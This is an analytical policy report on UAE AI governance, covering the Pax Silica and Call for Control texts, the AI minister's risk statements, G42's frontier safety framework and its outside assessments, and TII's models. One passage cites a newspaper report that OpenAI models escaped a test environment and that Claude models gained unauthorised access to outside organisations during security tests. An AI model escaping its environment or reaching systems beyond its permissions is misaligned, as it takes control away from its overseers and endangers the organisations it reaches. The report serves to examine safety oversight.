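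On regulation, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (copy from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs) supports "policies and frameworks that advance technological innovation and promote investment" and aims to "champion a pro-growth regulatory environment that fosters AI innovation". The rest covers energy, minerals, semiconductors, data centres, venture capital and joint exports of AI technology. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear. The closest reference is a hope that builders will be able to test, deploy and scale "secure and trusted AI ecosystems".

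American officials and the trade press described the statement more strongly than its wording supports. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* reported that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The signatories did prefer growth, but they did not promise to avoid strict rules for any particular kind of model, and they expressed even that preference with verbs such as "aim", "seek" and "intend".

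### Can a state keep to both texts?

Controls on frontier AI are compatible with attracting investment on most points. Shared incident reports and common standards need not slow investment, and may encourage it if companies can pass one set of tests instead of several. A government could also require independent tests of only the few most capable models and leave most AI businesses unregulated, much as California's Senate Bill 53 requires only large frontier developers to publish a safety framework.

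The June and September texts would be difficult to reconcile if a model failed a safety evaluation. For example, TII might want to publish a new Falcon model that an independent evaluator finds could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. The June signatories wanted to advance both open and closed models, and withholding the weights would disappoint investors and the developers waiting to build on them. But a government that released the weights anyway would make the September demand meaningless. A state could still claim to honour both texts by arguing that a dangerous model is not "secure and trusted", but it would have to put safety ahead of a launch that its own institute wanted.

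The National reported that, in the same month as the June statement, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable foreign nationals' access to its newest models, over concern that the models could be compromised and fall into the wrong hands. A State Department representative saw no conflict between American dominance and protecting critical technologies. Since Washington sponsored the pro-growth statement while imposing this restriction, the statement can hardly rule out controls on dangerous models. However, Helberg defined danger more narrowly than the Call's signatories, as threats to critical infrastructure and cybersecurity.

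The proposed international institution is harder to reconcile with American policy than with the June text, which does not mention one. In New Delhi in February, Kratsios said the administration would "totally reject global governance of AI", according to Common Dreams. A Gulf state that campaigned for the institution would be opposing the United States, its main chip supplier, but signing a call to explore the idea is a much smaller step.

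### Is the UAE hedging?

The UAE may be keeping its options open. It needs American chips, so it joins American initiatives on American terms. But US policy may change, and Europe or the UN may eventually write rules that affect data centres in Abu Dhabi. By backing the Call early, the UAE gives up almost nothing and improves its chance of helping to draft those rules.

The pressure to choose sides fits this reading. In August, *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on a draft US letter warning the 35 signatories that they could not also join China's rival AI framework. The Call came from Norway and Finland, and China was not on its first list, so the UAE could show interest in international rules without defying that warning. Any American annoyance over the Call evidently had not kept the UAE out of American-led groups, since in November it joined one again by signing the San Francisco Declaration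 on protecting sensitive AI technology. Qatar signed too, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026).

Emirati officials may instead see no need to hedge, because they want both rapid investment in AI and somebody to test the most dangerous models. Seven other countries on the Call's first list are also among the Pax Silica members that The National named: Australia, Finland, Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Norway and Singapore. Middle East AI News reported that all members signed the June statement on investment, which would include Norway and Finland, the Call's founders. Few people would conclude from this that the two founders were insincere about the Call.

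Emirati media have used the two vocabularies together. In Gulf News' *UAE, US deepen AI and technology partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026), the state news agency presented the June summit as part of a focus on "safe, inclusive and innovation-driven" AI, although the signatories did not use the word "safe". In November, The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) called a multinational approach to regulation essential. This editorial in an English-language Abu Dhabi newspaper is not a government position, but it suggests that the argument for regulation is at least acceptable in the capital.

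The second reading fits the texts better, because a state can mostly honour them together. It does not settle the UAE's motive, since compatible promises can also be a hedge. Norway and Finland drafted the Call and recruited other leaders, while the UAE is only known to have signed it. Stronger evidence of concern would be an Emirati order that G42 and TII let independent evaluators test their most capable models before release, or Emirati support at the UN for the proposed institution over American objections.

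## What do the UAE's AI minister and the World Governments Summit say about AI risk?

Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, has warned since January 2024 that AI could cause a catastrophe. He has also argued, before and after that date, that governments should adopt AI quickly. He usually leaves preventing a catastrophe to the UN, the major powers or a future treaty, and he has little authority over the Abu Dhabi organisations that build the country's models. He is vice-chair of the World Governments Summit, an annual conference in Dubai where Elon Musk and Sam Altman have called for oversight of AI.

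| Date | Danger he named | Remedy he proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Misinformation; "bad actors" who move faster than governments | A global treaty and an international scientific body |
| November 2023 | Overregulation and excessive fear | Better-trained officials and narrower rules |
| January 2024 | Rogue AI, deepfakes and deadly cyberattacks | A few simple laws for the whole world |
| October 2024 | Governments that act too late | Boundaries set in advance |
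| July 2026 | AI that makes "tyrannical" decisions; access for only a few | Wider access, infrastructure in more countries, a role for the UN |
| October 2026 | Autonomous weapons | Agreement among the major powers |

### Misinformation and overregulation, 2017 to 2023

In TIME's 2023 interview *Omar Al Olama*, the UAE's AI minister said the country created his post in 2017 because its leaders wanted it to be the best prepared for both the benefits and the harms of AI. He at first believed the UAE could manage this alone, but by the time of the interview he was certain it couldn't. He wanted a treaty that included everyone, and a body in which Chinese, American and Emirati scientists would work out "where the frontier is". His example of harm, a fake picture of a blast at the Pentagon that briefly moved the US stock market, was well short of a catastrophe.

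On 28 November 2023, less than four weeks after the UAE signed the Bletchley Declaration, Al Olama warned a forum in Abu Dhabi against regulating AI too much. *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers* (Hetzner, 2023) recounts his story about the Ottoman sultan who rejected the printing press in 1515. In the story, calligraphers feared for their jobs, religious scholars feared fake copies of the Quran, and advisers wanted to see how the machine affected other societies first. In Al Olama's telling, the Middle East then went without printing for 200 years. He compared the calligraphers' complaint to today's worries about jobs, and the scholars' to worries about misinformation.

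The story of the sultan's ban on the printing press is a reasonable argument against banning a whole technology, but it has little bearing on frontier safety. A printing press could not answer a novice's questions about growing a pathogen or act on its own. Proposals to test the few most capable models are nothing like the sultan's ban, because they would leave almost every other use of AI unaffected.

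He was more balanced in an interview with Al-Monitor the same month. He worried that fear played too large a part in public discussion, but also said governments should not be "blinded by the optimism". He called trying to regulate everything with "AI" in its name a non-starter.

In a public conversation with a CNN presenter, he went further. "You cannot govern AI", he said, according to Dubai Future Foundation's *Forward-thinking governments are best positioned to lead the development of AI applications*, and governments could govern only its "use cases". Governing use cases works for a bank's lending software, where the harm depends on what the bank does with it, but works badly for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The attacker will not declare the use in advance, so a government needs to know before the model's release what it can do. This is why frontier safety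 frameworks start from a model's capabilities.

### The warnings of 2024

Al Olama gave his strongest warning in a 2024 TIME opinion article, *I Was the First AI Minister in History*, where he called the potential for harm "colossal". He listed rogue AI that paralyses critical infrastructure, deepfakes that destroy trust in information, and cyberattacks that kill large numbers of people. Governments tightened nuclear rules after Chernobyl and air traffic rules after two airliners collided in Tenerife in 1977, but he argued that they must not wait for a catastrophe before acting on AI. Two of the dangers he listed, loss of control and major cyberattacks, are central to the frontier safety agenda, but the article does not mention biological weapons.

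Al Olama's proposed solution was much weaker than his account of the problem. He wanted a few universal laws as simple as science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics", the first of which forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. For example, an AI that could save only one of two patients would have to leave the choice to a human. That is a sensible rule for a hospital, but developers do not know how to make a model obey it reliably. Yoshua Bengio told a UN meeting in July 2026 that there were still "no known technical guarantees" that AI would follow human instructions, norms or laws. A government that took rogue AI seriously would need a way to find out whether a model was likely to break the rule, and Al Olama did not propose one.

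At Davos that same month, Al Olama ranked AI with climate change and pandemics as one of humanity's three big challenges and said officials had to understand it before regulating it, according to GZERO Media's *Understand AI first, then regulate, urges UAE AI minister*. In a press release carried by Zawya, he said more than 400 government officials had completed training equivalent to a master's degree, covering AI's ethics, benefits and implementation. This training may well help them buy and manage AI better, but testing a model for dangerous capabilities requires different skills.

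The minister's October 2024 warning was mostly about governments acting too slowly, not about loss of control, in which a model resists its operators. Alomar, in *AI will 'get out of hand' without boundaries, UAE minister warns*, reports that he compared AI to social media, which was already a problem by 2008 and for which governments were only now discussing solutions. He also said the problem wasn't new, because people had always used technology for both good and harm.

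By February 2026 he described a much more relaxed approach. On a panel at the New Delhi summit, he said the UAE had embraced ChatGPT immediately and would restrict such technology gradually if harm appeared, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *Conversation* (2026). This is defensible for harms that appear slowly and that a government can reverse, such as students cheating on essays. For a model that could shut down a power grid, it would mean waiting for the catastrophe, which he had warned against two years earlier. He may have meant it only for ordinary consumer products.

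### "Tyranny" in Geneva, July 2026

On 6 July 2026 Al Olama spoke for the UAE at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. He argued that people become tyrants through their decisions, and that since AI agents now make decisions too, a machine could become one. He then drew three protections against tyranny from political history, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*.

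One was the separation of power, by which he meant that "the many" should have access to AI. The term usually means dividing authority among institutions that can check one another, which wider access does not do. Another was decentralisation. His example was Emirati investment in AI infrastructure in Africa and South America, which puts computers in more countries but may leave Emirati investors in control of them. The last was an independent judiciary, which would let institutions such as the UN become "custodians" of where AI takes humanity.

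He started from a danger close to loss of control, but most of his remedies address the concentration of power among people. Giving more people access to an AI system would not help if the system acted against its operators' wishes, and it could make misuse worse. A UN custodian might help with both problems, depending on its powers, which he did not specify. He also did not mention testing models before release, although Secretary-General António Guterres had asked that morning for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common ways to evaluate risk. Speakers had only a few minutes each and the chair cut some of them off, so this omission is weak evidence of indifference.

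The argument is also awkward for his own country, because Sheikh Tahnoon both chairs Abu Dhabi's AI council and controls G42. That is close to the opposite of a separation of powers, and the speech did not mention it.

In preparing for Geneva, the UAE put development first. At a briefing in June, the UAE Mission to the UN (2026) listed expanding the opportunities of AI among its priorities and aligned itself with statements by the G77 group of developing countries and the League of Arab States. It also praised the UN's new scientific panel, which has an Emirati member, Tuka AlHanai. AlHanai appears to have worked in the panel's group on science, health, education and agriculture, rather than the group that covered security and loss of control.

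### Weapons, October 2026

Speaking about autonomous weapons in October 2026, Al Olama said the major powers must agree on how to regulate AI in destructive systems (Christou 2026, *'Minimise catastrophes'*). He had earlier told a defence conference that there was a pressing need to integrate AI into defence systems (Warner, *UAE minister lays out pressing need and challenges of integrating AI*). The two positions are compatible, because a government can want AI for surveillance and logistics and still want limits on machines that choose whom to kill.

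The UAE had already raised a related danger in March 2025, when Omran Sharaf, its assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, warned that militants could obtain futuristic weapons if governments did not put controls in place. *World must ensure AI weapons do not fall into wrong hands* (Stickings, 2025) quotes him as saying that some violent groups already had ballistic technology that some states lacked. This is a concrete security worry for the UAE and is closer to the frontier agenda's concern with misuse than most of what Al Olama has said.

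Autonomous weapons and frontier models are largely separate problems. A drone that picks its own targets can run on a small model far less capable than frontier models, and a treaty banning such drones would not cover a model that helps design pathogens. Al Olama's use of the word "catastrophes" in October is therefore poor evidence that he wants frontier models tested.

Between 2023 and 2026 the minister warned of increasingly serious dangers, and after AI agents spread he began to talk about machines that make decisions themselves. He remained optimistic and continued to prefer international solutions. He asked for a treaty in 2023, universal laws in 2024, UN custodians in July 2026 and a deal among the major powers in October 2026. He was right that one country cannot manage AI alone, but his proposals give the responsibility to others, even though the UAE could require tests of its own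 companies' models without waiting for anyone.

### What his office can decide

Al Olama sits in the federal Cabinet and has described his job as giving "at least some sort of coordination" to AI across government. His clearest known influence is on foreign policy. In October 2024 the Cabinet approved a position on international AI policy that his office and Sharaf's had drafted together, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Cabinet approves UAE's stance on AI Policy* (2024).

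Parts of that position go further than his speeches. The UAE would back global rules making each state responsible if it built AI tools that "could cause harm or destabilization". It would also argue for transparency and built-in checkpoints in AI tools, so that governments could enforce standards. If other states adopted the rules on responsibility, the UAE would have to answer for the models that TII and G42 develop. The foreign minister's signature on the September 2026 Call fits this policy, so it is less likely to have been a passing gesture.

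His other jobs are about promoting growth. In Dubai he chairs the Chamber of Digital Economy and is vice-chair of a committee under the crown prince, Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, according to the Government of Dubai Media Office. At its meeting in June 2026, the committee heard how many start-ups a new business hub had attracted. He is also deputy managing director of the Dubai Future Foundation. These jobs give him good reason to worry that safety rules will put off investors.

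Al Olama has no seat on Abu Dhabi's AI council, but he can draft a policy for the Cabinet, train officials and argue for a treaty. If G42 were about to release a dangerous model, he could object, but he has no known power to stop the release. The domestic rules might give that power to another body, and his speeches would be poor evidence of whether that body would use it.

### The World Governments Summit

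The World Governments Summit brings heads of government, ministers and company executives to Dubai. Speaking there by video link in February 2023, Elon Musk called AI "one of the biggest risks to the future of civilization". He wanted governments to regulate its safety as they regulate cars, aircraft and medicines, and he accepted that this might slow development.

On 13 February 2024, Al Olama interviewed Altman, the head of OpenAI, by video link. Altman repeated his proposal for an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. He said he was less interested in "killer robots" than in AI systems that spread through society and go badly wrong without anyone intending harm. He also said the UAE was well placed to lead discussion of rules for AI. He may have had commercial reasons to praise his hosts, since OpenAI later became G42's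 partner in Stargate UAE, but he had been proposing the agency since 2023.

On the day of Altman's interview, Al Olama opened a Responsible AI Forum at the summit, with ministers, technology leaders and other experts. The Arabic-language newspaper Al Khaleej reported that its aim was to explore the future of AI and strengthen international efforts.

It is unclear whether any of these sessions led to a policy, a fund or an institution. The agency Altman proposed resembles the international institution in the September 2026 Call, but Norway and Finland launched the Call. Al Olama had also already pointed to the nuclear agency's safety rules in his TIME article, a month before he interviewed Altman. There is no comparable record of what speakers proposed on AI risk at the 2025 and 2026 summits, so the subject may have since become more or less prominent there.

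Inviting Musk and Altman is weak evidence of concern about AI risk, because a government that cared only about investment and prestige would have invited them too. The summit does give the UAE an unusual opportunity, because it meets every year and the UAE controls the agenda, whereas the AI summits change hosts each time. The UAE could use it to report on how G42 and TII test their models, or to propose a testing agreement to other governments.

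### What audiences at home hear

Two UAE news reports gave very different accounts of the Geneva speech. The National, an English-language newspaper in Abu Dhabi, led with the warning about tyranny. The state news agency's English report, Aletihad's *Omar Sultan Al Olama participates in UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), left it out. According to that report, Al Olama highlighted a plan to integrate AI agents into 50% of government operations within two years and called for a shift from "individual AI models" to "integrated ecosystems" of governments, critical sectors and society. Neither point is in the UN transcript of his speech, so the agency may have used a longer written text or remarks from another session.

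The plan for agents fits poorly with the warning. An agent that renews trade licences is not a catastrophic risk, but a government that feared tyrannical decisions by machines would have had reason to describe its safeguards alongside its target. The shift away from individual models is harder to explain, because less than three months later the UAE backed the Call, which asks for mandatory testing of each model before release. Emirati officials may believe that both are necessary, or the two ministries may have different ideas.

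The state agency's milder version was also in English, so language alone does not explain the difference, and the audience may matter more. In February 2026 Al Olama lectured at the National Defence College (2026) to officers and officials with a professional interest in cyberattacks and weapons. The college's account of the lecture emphasises the UAE's AI strategy and its ambition to raise its global standing. But this public summary may omit anything sensitive, so it is a poor guide to what the officers discussed.

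There is little evidence in Arabic about Al Olama himself. Al Khaleej reported that at the Responsible AI Forum in 2024 he praised the summit as a bridge between governments and spoke of collective action and prosperity. Less than a month earlier, he had written about rogue AI in TIME. His speech was much milder than the article, but opening speeches are usually mild in any language.

The Arabic press is more direct. On 21 September 2026, the day the Call appeared, the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan published a long article on whether safety controls were keeping up with AI's capabilities. It described how OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment in July and reached another company's systems, and how Anthropic's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during security tests. It added that the incidents happened in testing, some of it with deliberately weakened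 safeguards, and did not mean that AI was out of control in everyday use. The newspaper sought comment from technology companies, including Microsoft's UAE office and the security firm Group-IB. An Arabic newspaper in Dubai can therefore cover loss of control, and an official who discussed it in Arabic would not be breaking a taboo.

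## What does G42's frontier safety framework require, and has G42 carried it out?

The UAE's AI minister has no known power to stop G42 from releasing a dangerous model, so the first check on such a release would be G42's own rules. These are in its Frontier AI Safety Framework, which it published on time, on 6 February 2025. The framework requires G42 to test its models for two dangers, automated cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, and to restrict or pause any model it cannot make safe. G42 also promised yearly outside reviews and public reports. It has named a board to run the framework and launched a public testing platform, but it is unclear whether it has done the rest.

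### What the companies promised in Seoul

G42 wrote the framework to keep a promise it made on 21 May 2024, when sixteen organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists two organisations from the UAE, G42 and TII, among the original signatories. Only the United States had more, and South Korea, the co-host, also had two.

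Stickings reported in *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (2024) that before the next summit, in France, each signatory had to publish which risks it would find intolerable and how it would measure them. The UK government said the signatories also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. A company that breaks the commitments mainly risks its reputation.

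G42 published its framework four days before the deadline, the opening of the Paris summit on 10 February 2025. Twelve of the twenty signatories published full frameworks, and IBM and Samsung published similar documents, according to the March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The other six, including TII and the French company Mistral, had published no such document when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field.

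### Which dangers the framework covers

The framework applies to models that G42 develops, from training until after release. G42 started with its own list of worrying capabilities, including biological risks, cybersecurity and autonomous operation in specialised fields. It then refined the list with METR and SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They prioritised capabilities that could do the most harm and that testers could feasibly measure.

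This process produced two capability thresholds. A model crosses the biological threshold if it enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or if it helps design new weapons that could do substantially more damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it automates powerful attacks "in a way that could cause critical damage".

G42 applies the biological threshold to chatbots and to models trained on DNA, proteins and chemical molecules, which can help scientists design new substances. It plans to test these specialized models but admits that there is less research on how to evaluate them. They matter more for G42 than for most AI companies because it also works in molecular biology.

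The framework sets thresholds only for biology and cybersecurity, according to the list quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. G42's publicity is inconsistent about autonomy. In its press release, G42 (2025) said the thresholds would cover "autonomous decision-making risks", but on its website it describes autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as potential future additions.

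G42's framework doesn't require anyone to test for loss of control, in which a model evades human oversight. The day after G42 signed the commitments, the UAE government agreed in Seoul that such a model could pose a severe risk.

Leaving autonomy out was defensible in early 2025 because tests for it were immature, Meta's framework also omitted it, and METR, which specialises in measuring what AI systems can do on their own, had helped with the list. G42 was also one of only three companies that Stelling and colleagues credited with more than a minimal explanation of what they had excluded. These reasons look weaker now that the UAE has backed the September 2026 Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which was partly a response to failures of control.

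### How test results trigger safeguards

G42 has four levels of safeguards against misuse and four levels of security to protect the model weights from theft.

| Level | Aim of the safeguards against misuse | Aim of the security around the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No new measures for catastrophic risk | No new measures; G42 may publish the weights |
| 2 | Even a determined user cannot reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Criminals, terrorists and state-sponsored groups are highly unlikely to get the weights |
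| 3 | The model resists sophisticated attempts at misuse | The weights and key algorithmic secrets are safe from concerted, state-backed theft |
| 4 | The model resists concerted, state-backed attempts at misuse | The weights are safe from concerted, state-backed theft |

Level 2 is the most important for now, because a model that crosses either threshold needs level 2 safeguards against misuse and level 2 protection for its weights. The measures against misuse include real-time monitoring and filters on users' prompts. To protect the weights, G42 would limit access by role and location, keep the weights on separate networks, and ask staff and outsiders to try to break in.

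G42 has thought less about the higher levels. Its security aims for levels 3 and 4 are almost the same, and level 4 even drops the reference to algorithmic secrets. No current threshold requires either level. G42 says it will write a more advanced threshold, with stronger safeguards, once a model crosses a current one.

### One model's path from first test to release

Suppose G42 trains a new Arabic and English model and hopes to publish its weights. Testers start with public benchmarks, using LAB-Bench and WMDP-Bio for biology, and Cybench and eyeballvul for hacking. They also fine-tune the model, give it tools and look for ways around its refusals, to try to find out everything it can do. They may test it in Arabic too, which is sensible because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in another language.

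They then compare the scores with those of another company's model that evaluators have judged to be "definitively below the capability threshold". If the new model scores lower, G42 presumes that it is also below the threshold and may publish the weights. This shortcut saves a smaller developer from repeating expensive tests, but the result depends heavily on which model G42 picks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its stricter safeguards, so a G42 model that only matched it could not rely on the shortcut.

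If a model does better in biology than any model that evaluators have cleared, G42 must study it in more depth. Testers compare its answers about weapons development with those of experts. They may also run a more ambitious test, an uplift trial with realistic but safe laboratory experiments. If beginners with the model do far better than those without it, G42 might reasonably conclude that the model has crossed the threshold.

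G42 can then no longer publish the weights, because level 2 security is meant to keep them from outsiders. It could still sell access through a monitored service. If testers can still trick that service into giving weapons advice, G42 must restrict deployment, though the framework does not specify how far. G42 might limit access to vetted biologists, for example, or allow none at all. If G42 cannot secure the weights, it must pause further development of the model.

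The procedure has two weak points. G42 doesn't specify a benchmark score or experimental result that would count as crossing a threshold, so its staff would have to judge this while colleagues were waiting to launch. G42 must also have the safeguards in place before the model reaches the threshold, and it will have missed that deadline if the first in-depth test shows that the model is already past it.

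### Comparison with OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The table compares G42's thresholds with those in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which was in force in December 2025, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework still covers all four of these dangers, as well as harmful manipulation.

| Danger | G42 | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
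|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Helps a beginner make one, or helps design far more damaging ones | High: helps a novice create a known threat. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
| Cyberattacks | Automates powerful attacks that could cause critical damage | High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
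| Automated AI research | None | High: as useful as a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: fully automated research | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or can replace any of Google's AI research teams |
| Undermining human control | None | A subject for research, with no threshold | Illustrative thresholds |

G42's threshold for a model that could help a beginner with a biology textbook make a weapon is about as strict as OpenAI's. The companies differ more on models that could help create new and deadlier weapons. OpenAI puts these in its Critical category and would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. G42 requires only level 2, the same response as for helping a beginner.

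G42's cyber threshold could be stricter than OpenAI's, since G42's includes attacks on unsecured targets. But its terms "powerful" and "critical damage" are vague enough that two testers could reasonably disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

### Who decides inside G42

A Frontier AI Governance Board oversees testing, compliance and incident response. Andrew Jackson, G42's chief responsible AI officer, leads the board, as Cabral reported in *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework*. The other members G42 named at the launch were Alexander Trafton, the head of technology risk; Martin Edelman, the general counsel; and Adele O'Herlihy, the head of responsible AI.

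All four were G42 executives, and Jackson was also chief executive of Inception, the G42 company that builds AI models. If Inception had wanted to release a model that did worryingly well in a biology test, Jackson, as head of the board, would have been judging his own company's product. Inception also ran the suite of safety tests. The people who built a model know best how to test it, and an executive who runs the company can stop a launch, but these overlapping roles make the promised outside reviews much more important.

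It is also unclear what would happen if the board and G42's leaders disagreed. Because the board is a committee of employees, it could probably delay a release only as long as Sheikh Tahnoon allowed.

### What outside assessments found

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR checked each company's framework for nine elements. G42 was one of six companies whose frameworks it found to have all nine, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. METR did not grade how good each element was.

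Stelling and colleagues, who worked at SaferAI, scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher first scored how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, another scored governance, and two more checked all the results. These four areas counted equally.

| Area | G42 | Median of the twelve | Highest score |
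|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 17% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Analysing risks | 18% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Treating risks | 24% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Governance | 38% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 24% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

G42 came third overall, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, because it scored well on governance, particularly for its board and its promises of internal and external audits. If only the other three areas were averaged, it would come fifth, behind both companies and only slightly above the median.

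On individual criteria, G42 scored 90% for describing the security that each threshold requires, one of its best marks. It scored zero for a method of working out how a model might lead to harm, and zero for ways to show that a model would not itself act dangerously. Its promise to pause scored 25%, partly because it applies when security fails but not when the safeguards against misuse fail. The researchers also criticised G42 for not committing to share its evaluation results.

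SaferAI had a conflict of interest, because it helped G42 write the framework that its researchers then graded. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check them. The low marks suggest that they were not simply protecting their own work. Still, a company that takes SaferAI's advice is likely to do better on SaferAI's criteria, and G42 scored only three percentage points higher than Meta. METR also advised G42.

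The ranking is also slightly out of date, since Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. More seriously, Stelling and colleagues graded only documents, so a company that promised yearly audits and never held one would get the same score as a company that held them all.

### What G42 has delivered

G42 planned to introduce the framework in stages, with the board and basic security in the first six months and the main safeguards within a year. All of this should therefore have been in place by February 2026.

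| Promise | Due | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | February 2025 | Done on 6 February 2025 |
| Set up a governance board | August 2025 | G42 named four members at the launch |
| Expand monitoring and red-teaming | February 2026 | Unclear |
| Publish a yearly transparency report | First by about February 2026 | Unclear |
| Undergo a yearly external review | First by about February 2026 | Unclear |
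| Test its models against the thresholds | Throughout each model's life | Unclear for any particular model |
| Keep refining the framework | Continuously | No revision mentioned on G42's page in May 2026 |

The clearest practical step is the X-Risks Leaderboard, an open platform G42 launched with the framework to measure models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Somebody at Inception had to write or collect the tests and run models through them, so G42 had at least some people testing models for dangerous capabilities in early 2025. It is unclear whether G42 has kept the platform up to date or used it to decide whether to release one of its own models.

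The transparency report is the most useful of the promised documents. Ideally it would list the models G42 had tested, their scores, the outside models used for comparison and any releases the board had delayed. But G42 promised only "key safety insights and risk assessments", so a report without test results could meet that commitment.

G42 does not seem to have changed its thresholds. METR quoted the same list in March and December 2025, and in May 2026 G42 still offered the framework for download without mentioning a new version. G42 has to update the framework only after a model crosses a threshold. But AI systems have become far better at working on their own since February 2025, and a company using the framework regularly would probably have reconsidered how it treats autonomy by now.

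The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists Sreejith Balakrishnan of G42 alongside people from Meta, Microsoft, Huawei and the Korean safety institute. This suggests that somebody at the company still follows international work on AI safety, but it doesn't show how G42 tests its models.

It is also unclear whether the same four people still sit on the board. G42 has discussed selling a majority stake to a US company, and a new owner could strengthen the framework or quietly drop it.

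By publishing a framework, G42 has done better than the six signatories that published nothing, and it is not the only company with a doubtful record after publication. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without the results it had promised to share. But publishing was the easiest part of the Seoul commitments, and there is very little evidence that the framework has affected any G42 decision about a real model.

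### G42 trains no model near the thresholds

A sceptic could argue that this matters little because G42's best-known models, the open-weight Arabic and English Jais family, are well behind the leading systems in general ability. METR names G42 and Magic, an American start-up, among companies that had not yet trained and deployed frontier models and had promised to run intensive tests only later. If every Jais model passes the first comparison easily, G42 never has to pay for a laboratory study, delay a launch or turn away a customer.

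The framework has probably cost G42 very little so far, so it is weak evidence that the company's owners fear a catastrophe.

The framework could still be useful later. Rules are easier to agree on before there is a finished model and a launch date, and G42 has the money and partners to become a more serious developer. It might also get close to a threshold without training a frontier model, because a specialised model trained on DNA or proteins can be much smaller than a leading chatbot. G42 could do well in that field with the computing power it already has.

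Another route would be to adapt a powerful open-weight model from another company. G42 refers to "our models", which could reasonably include an adapted one, but a manager might argue that the original developer had already done the testing. G42 could settle this by adding one sentence to its framework.

### The framework does not cover G42's tenants

The more serious objection is that G42's thresholds would not apply to the most capable model in an Abu Dhabi data centre if another company owned it, which is likely. G42's main business may be renting out computing power. It is building Stargate UAE, but OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it.

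This is a modest problem for the largest tenants. OpenAI and Microsoft have their own safety frameworks, and G42 would add little by repeating their tests. It probably could not repeat them anyway, because neither company is likely to give G42 an unreleased model.

Smaller tenants are more worrying. A biotechnology start-up with no safety framework might rent a few thousand chips from G42 and train a model that can design dangerous pathogens. G42 would not have to test the model, ask about it or stop serving the customer. It has promised the US government that it will check who uses its American chips, but an approved customer would pass that check whatever it was training.

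G42 isn't breaching its Seoul commitments here, because they cover only the models and systems that signatories develop or deploy themselves. Other cloud companies limit their promises in the same way. Amazon, for example, promises not to deploy dangerous models "developed by Amazon", which leaves out models that its customers train. But this omission matters more at G42, because its data centres are growing much faster than its reputation as a developer.

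G42 could narrow it through its contracts, for example by requiring any customer that trains a model above a certain size, or on dangerous biological data, to publish a safety framework and show the results of an independent test. Some customers would leave for a competitor with fewer requirements, so such a clause would be better evidence of real concern than anything in the present framework.

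## How much of the work at TII and MBZUAI concerns dangerous capabilities?

Little of the known safety work at Abu Dhabi's two state-backed AI laboratories concerns dangerous capabilities. MBZUAI, the AI university, has put its K2 models through tens of thousands of safety tests, but most of these check whether a model refuses a harmful request. They show much less about how useful the model would be to someone who got past the refusal. TII, which makes the Falcon models, promised in Seoul to publish a frontier safety framework but does not appear to have done so.

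Both laboratories publish their model weights, so neither can recall a model that turns out to be dangerous.

### TII and the Falcon models

In 2023 TII released a Falcon model with 180 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that give a rough guide to a model's size. Its recent models are much smaller. Falcon H1R, from January 2026, has 7 billion parameters and specialises in reasoning. TII launched Falcon-H1 Arabic the same month. Technology Innovation Institute's *Abu Dhabi's TII Launches Falcon-H1 Arabic* (2026) advertises it as the best performer on a public leaderboard for Arabic models.

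In October 2026 TII launched three more models, according to the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan. The main one, Falcon-Emirati, also has 7 billion parameters, and TII built it to understand the Emirati dialect and its idioms, Al-Ittihad reported. *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) presents it as a model that learns "the dialect, the culture, and the nuance". *Introducing Falcon ASR* (Muneer, Saraf and Gundluru, 2026) describes a speech-recognition model that TII published the same week. Understanding the Emirati dialect is not a capability that frontier safety researchers worry about, though it may be very useful in the UAE.

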